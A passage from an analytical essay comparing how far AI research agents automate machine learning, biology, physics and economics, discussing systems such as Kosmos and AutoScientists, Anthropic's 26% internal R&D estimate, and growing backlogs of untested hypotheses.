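- The subject itself is easier. Language models may know machine learning especially well, for example because so much of its code is public.
- Digital experiments are easier in any subject, because an agent can write, run and repeat them without help.
- Only small problems with a reliable score are easier, and machine learning happens to have many of them.

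The explanations make different predictions about cases other than small machine learning experiments.

| Source of the advantage | Digital biology | Costly machine learning | Open-ended questions in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Harder than machine learning | Still easy | Easy |
| Digital experiments | About as easy | Possible without people, but slow | Easy |
| Small problems with a reliable score | Easy only where a score exists | Hard | Hard |

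Comparing machine learning with biology, and cheap digital experiments with slow or costly ones, gives four combinations. Each now has at least one example.

| | Cheap digital experiments | Slow or costly experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The AI Scientist wrote complete papers, one of which scored well enough for a workshop | The *Athanor* agents trained a small language model over more than four days |
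| Biology | Kosmos analysed existing data and wrote reports, and AutoScientists built prediction programs | Robin proposed drugs for people to test, and other agents used robots for a narrow range of experiments |

The *Athanor* agents spent most of their time waiting for jobs, but they launched the jobs themselves. In biology, moving from stored data to living cells usually requires people to do the bench work or build a robot for it. Whether an experiment runs on a computer therefore greatly affects how many steps an agent can do alone, while the experiment's running time affects how quickly the agent can finish them.

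The comparison is rough because the four boxes contain different systems, language models and standards of success. The digital biology box is the most useful because it covers a field other than machine learning, with experiments that still run on a computer.

### Kosmos: biology without a laboratory

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, the company that FutureHouse's founders started. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad question. For up to 12 hours, some agents write and run code to analyse the data while others read papers. The system keeps a shared record of what they find and uses it to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. It ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

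To measure accuracy, the team gave expert scientists 102 statements from three reports, without the supporting code or citations. The experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and the total of 102.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
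| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The sample had only 19 interpretations, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. But The AI Scientist's dual-scale paper showed a similar pattern, with correct numbers and a doubtful explanation for them. Mitchener and colleagues found that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims, and they suspect that it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. If machine learning were simply the easier subject, its agents should interpret results better than biology agents, but there is little sign that they do.

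At 79.4% accuracy, about five of the roughly 25 statements in each finding of a Kosmos report would be wrong on average, and the reader doesn't know which. The links let readers check the statements, but Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

One of Kosmos's findings depended on laboratory work that the system could not do itself. Researchers had cooled mice by switching on certain brain cells, which protected the animals' brains from injury, and had then measured the chemicals in the brains. Kosmos concluded from these measurements that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The researchers had already reached the same conclusion in work they had not yet published.

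Kosmos also argued that the brains were making fewer new nucleotides. The data could not settle this because they showed the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure more mice. In the original experiment, they waited at least three weeks after injecting each mouse before checking that the treatment worked. A machine learning agent could often test a similar claim by changing a line of code and running the program again.

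Academic groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that one full run did work that would take them about six months. The company's calculation, which allows 15 minutes per paper and two hours per data analysis, gives about four months. Both figures measure the amount of work rather than its value, and the six-month estimate comes from collaborators, not independent judges. Still, Kosmos did much more than a biology version of hyperparameter search. It chose and tested its own hypotheses and reproduced another group's findings about how manufacturing conditions affect solar cells.

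### AutoScientists: the same agents in two subjects

A fairer comparison would give the same agents problems from both subjects. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) comes close to this. Its system normally has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three propose experiments and six carry them out. The agents criticise each other's proposals before using any computing time, keep a list of ideas that failed, and regroup when progress stops.

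For biology, the team used BioML-Bench, a set of 24 tasks in medical imaging, drug discovery, protein engineering and the study of single cells. One task is to predict which compounds block hERG, a protein that helps control the heartbeat. The benchmark ranks each entry against public human entries. On average, AutoScientists beat 74.4% of the human entries, while Autoresearch, a simpler single-agent system with the same computing budget, beat 66.1%. The standard errors are six and seven points, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

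For machine learning, both systems tried to make a small language model learn faster. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to get to a prediction error that Autoresearch reached in 65. Starting from a program it had already improved, AutoScientists found seven more improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments.

So the same method of organising agents helped in both subjects, as we would expect if digital experiments are easier to automate whatever they are about. But the results don't show which subject was easier, because we can't compare a rank among human entries with a number of experiments.

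A bigger problem with using AutoScientists as evidence about biology is that its biomedical tasks are machine learning tasks that use biological data. The agents had to write programs that predict well, without having to explain how a protein works, and each task came with a score. The results therefore fit the third explanation, about well-scored problems, just as well. Kosmos is the better test of digital biology because it was not given a score to improve.

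Within the benchmark, Gao and colleagues found medical imaging the hardest of the four areas, and note that each imaging task requires training a larger model. Protein engineering was the easiest, and both systems beat 97% of the human entries. Biology therefore contains both easy and hard problems for the same agents, and the amount of computation an experiment needs may be part of the reason.

### Physics, with and without experiments

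Work by Gusev and Bernal Neira allows a more direct comparison of digital and laboratory research, though this was not their aim. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area, they proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has yet carried out.

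The topics included thermodynamics and the rate at which particles clump together. A physicist can study much of this with equations and simulations, so the agents could often check their own work by proof or computation. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed, but reviewing all of it would take them months. The results are promising evidence that agents are suited to physics that can be done on a computer, but they don't give an error rate.

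A more famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had proved in 88 hours that solutions can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, took another 17 hours.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can solve only small problems. An outside estimate is that such a run would cost a paying customer several million to about ten million dollars. But the problem had a very reliable check, and for these agents that may have mattered more than the problem's size.

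The result also counts against the view that machine learning is the easiest subject to automate. The AI Scientist's best-known paper reported that a method did not help, while agents in mathematics and theoretical physics have answered questions that experts had worked on for decades. These results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a newer model and far more computing. But if machine learning were much easier to automate, its agents would probably have produced something equally impressive by now.

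### The material matters more than the task

*AutoResearch AI*, the May 2026 survey that grades systems from L0 to L4, explains these differences by calling the advantage of computational fields "substrate-level rather than task-level". The substrate is the material a researcher works on, such as code, cells or patients. Forming a hypothesis and testing it are much the same task in any field, but a program is easier to change, run, copy and inspect than a cell.

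The survey lists several properties that determine how much an agent can do alone. The examples in this table compare three kinds of research.

| Property | Small neural network | Drug tested on cells | Effect of a past economic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the researcher change it? | Almost any part | Some conditions | No |
| How fast and cheap is feedback? | Minutes, for cents | Days or weeks, for much more | The analysis is cheap, but new data may take years |
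| Can the researcher see what happens inside? | Software can record every number | Only what the instruments measure | Only what people recorded |
| Can the researcher undo a step? | Yes, by restoring a file | No, but new cells can replace the old ones | No |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Usually little is at stake | More is at stake as the drug gets closer to patients | Policymakers may act on a wrong answer |

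The work in the economic example is entirely digital. An agent can download the data, write the statistical code and run it in seconds. Yet the survey rates economics and the social sciences at an early-to-middle L2, below biology. Suppose employment rises after a tax cut. A program can measure the rise exactly, but it can't rerun the year without the tax cut to find out what caused the rise. Climate scientists have plenty of data and good simulations, but they can't rerun the real climate either.

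Running experiments on a computer therefore makes research easier to automate only if the results also answer the research question. In machine learning they often do, because the researcher wants to understand the network itself, which is in the computer. In economics, the computer contains only records of the economy, and Kosmos likewise had only records of the mice.

The survey makes a similar distinction within physics. Agents can do more where equations and simulators can test the results than where the work depends on instruments, which need calibration and vary in behavior. The survey rates no field above L2, because people still have to verify the results in every field. Its ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they predate the Navier–Stokes proof.

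According to the survey, running a program can't show whether a result is important or holds more widely, even with the easiest material. Open-ended questions in machine learning therefore remain hard, as expected under the third explanation.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues add that biomedical agents have to learn from results that are few, late and noisy. Tests that are both slow and uninformative are much worse than tests with only one of these problems.

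To see why, suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and a test gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each supporting result multiplies the odds in favour by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Five supporting results in a row leave the probability just under 99%, and a sixth raises the odds to

(0.7 / 0.3)⁶ ≈ 161 to 1

or more than 99%. If each test takes ten minutes, the six take an hour. If each takes two weeks, they take 12 weeks. A test that was right 99% of the time would need only one round.

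Running six tests at once saves time unless they share the same flaw, as the uncorrected measurements in Google's aptamer study did.

Zitnik and colleagues see a role for agents in biology. They describe a way of working in which AI reviews hypotheses as results arrive and records which result belongs to which hypothesis, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. They also say the evidence for a full loop in biomedicine is often anecdotal so far.

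### What Anthropic's 26% measures

The systems above mostly worked on research problems prepared for them. Inside an AI company, machine learning research also includes large training runs, unclear goals and expensive decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

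The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into a tree of 542 broader and narrower categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
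4. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from 0 to 5.

At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise, and at level 5 it works without people. Claude did none of the work at level 5, but more than 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI and people collaborate.

The scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has also published a list of the tasks involved in AI research. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and asks readers to report any missing tasks.

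Using Claude as the judge makes it possible to rate thousands of tasks, but Claude may overestimate its own contribution or misunderstand what people did. Using a separate copy of Claude as the judge doesn't solve this if both copies have the same blind spots. Written records may also leave out work that people did in conversation or in their heads, which could include some of the hardest decisions.

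The rise from less than 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed. If Claude's contribution to each of 100 tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading, a slightly better model could move 26 of them across it and raise the estimate from 0 to 26%. Large improvements could also leave the estimate unchanged if no task crossed the line.

Nor does the figure show how much faster the research went. Suppose that 26% of the work took 26% of the time. If that part took no time at all and everything else went on as before, the company would work only

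1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

as fast. In reality, the tasks Claude leads still take some time, and Claude also speeds up much of the rest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the company's own August risk report, AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used a different method and reached a higher estimate. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output need not have grown as much, but if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher produces. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's estimate may be compatible with the lower one, because a researcher who produces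 twice as much still has to wait for training runs.

METR later examined Anthropic from inside and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the speed-up themselves.

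The estimate shows that agents can do a substantial part of real AI development, including at a company whose experiments are often expensive. It can't show that machine learning is easier to automate than other subjects, because nobody has applied the same ratings to a biology company of similar size and wealth. Anthropic's staff also know AI tools unusually well and have a strong reason to use them.

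### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up some stages of research more than others, work should pile up before the slow stages. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu.

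A modest increase in the number of proposed hypotheses can create a backlog. A laboratory that can test four hypotheses a month keeps up as long as its scientists propose no more than four. If AI helps them propose six and the laboratory still tests four, they will have 24 untested hypotheses after a year.

Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, including checking and experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, in the survey, 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Hall's Scientific American article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that AI helps less in the laboratory.

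A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, because scientists with more ideas can pick better ones. The figures are also the scientists' own impressions, and an average over many fields can't show whether machine learning researchers have shorter backlogs than biologists. Cheap experiments should help machine learning researchers, but checking the results would still be a problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a backlog of unreviewed results in fields where agents could run the tests on a computer.

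Data on how scientists use chatbots suggest the same thing. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

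### Steps, reliability and value

People who disagree about whether AI has automated a field are often measuring different things. Some count the steps that software can do, while others ask how often the results are right or whether anyone needed them. A field can be far ahead on one measure and behind on another.

| Field | Share of steps automated | Reliability | Value of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
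| Machine learning with small networks | All of them, from idea to paper | The code now usually works, but explanations need checking | Mostly small so far |
| AI development at Anthropic | Claude leads 26% of the work, by the company's estimate | People supervise, and the estimate includes no error rate | The estimate does not measure it |
| Mathematics and theoretical physics | Nearly all in some projects | Very high where software checks every step of a proof | Includes answers to famous questions |
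| Digital biology | Analysis, reading and reports, while people supply the data | 79.4% of the sampled Kosmos statements were accurate | Some new findings, which experts have to pick out |
| Laboratory biology | Ideas and analysis, with robots for a narrow range of bench work | Physical tests catch many wrong ideas if the controls are good | Promising drug candidates and cheaper methods, but no new treatments yet |

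Machine learning differs most clearly from biology in the share of research steps an agent can do by itself. An agent can complete every stage of a small machine learning project, while a biology agent needs existing data, a robot or a person at the bench. Machine learning has this advantage because its experiments are digital, so other computational fields can share it.

Reliability depends more on how good the checks are. Agents have improved quickly at tasks where they can run somebody else's code and compare the output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. *AutoResearch AI* lists the benchmark as covering a mix of sciences, so this skill is not specific to machine learning. But reproducing a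 paper's numbers doesn't show that its conclusion is right.

Agents are also improving at deciding what to do next, which affects both reliability and value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It was making single decisions within projects that people had already chosen, which is easier than deciding which project deserves a year of work.

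Value is the hardest of the three to measure, and machine learning has no obvious advantage there. Automated reviewers accept many papers that conferences reject, and they may do no better in other fields. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with their ratings. A model trained on the ratings did better, so software can learn some of this judgement.

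The scientists' ratings are not a perfect standard either, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and preferred likely ideas to new ones. The study found that no language model proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist, unless asked to. This is a serious gap because researchers often need to know that something doesn't work. Reviewers found the AI Scientist's workshop paper useful because it reported that a method didn't work, though the system had set out to show that the method would help.
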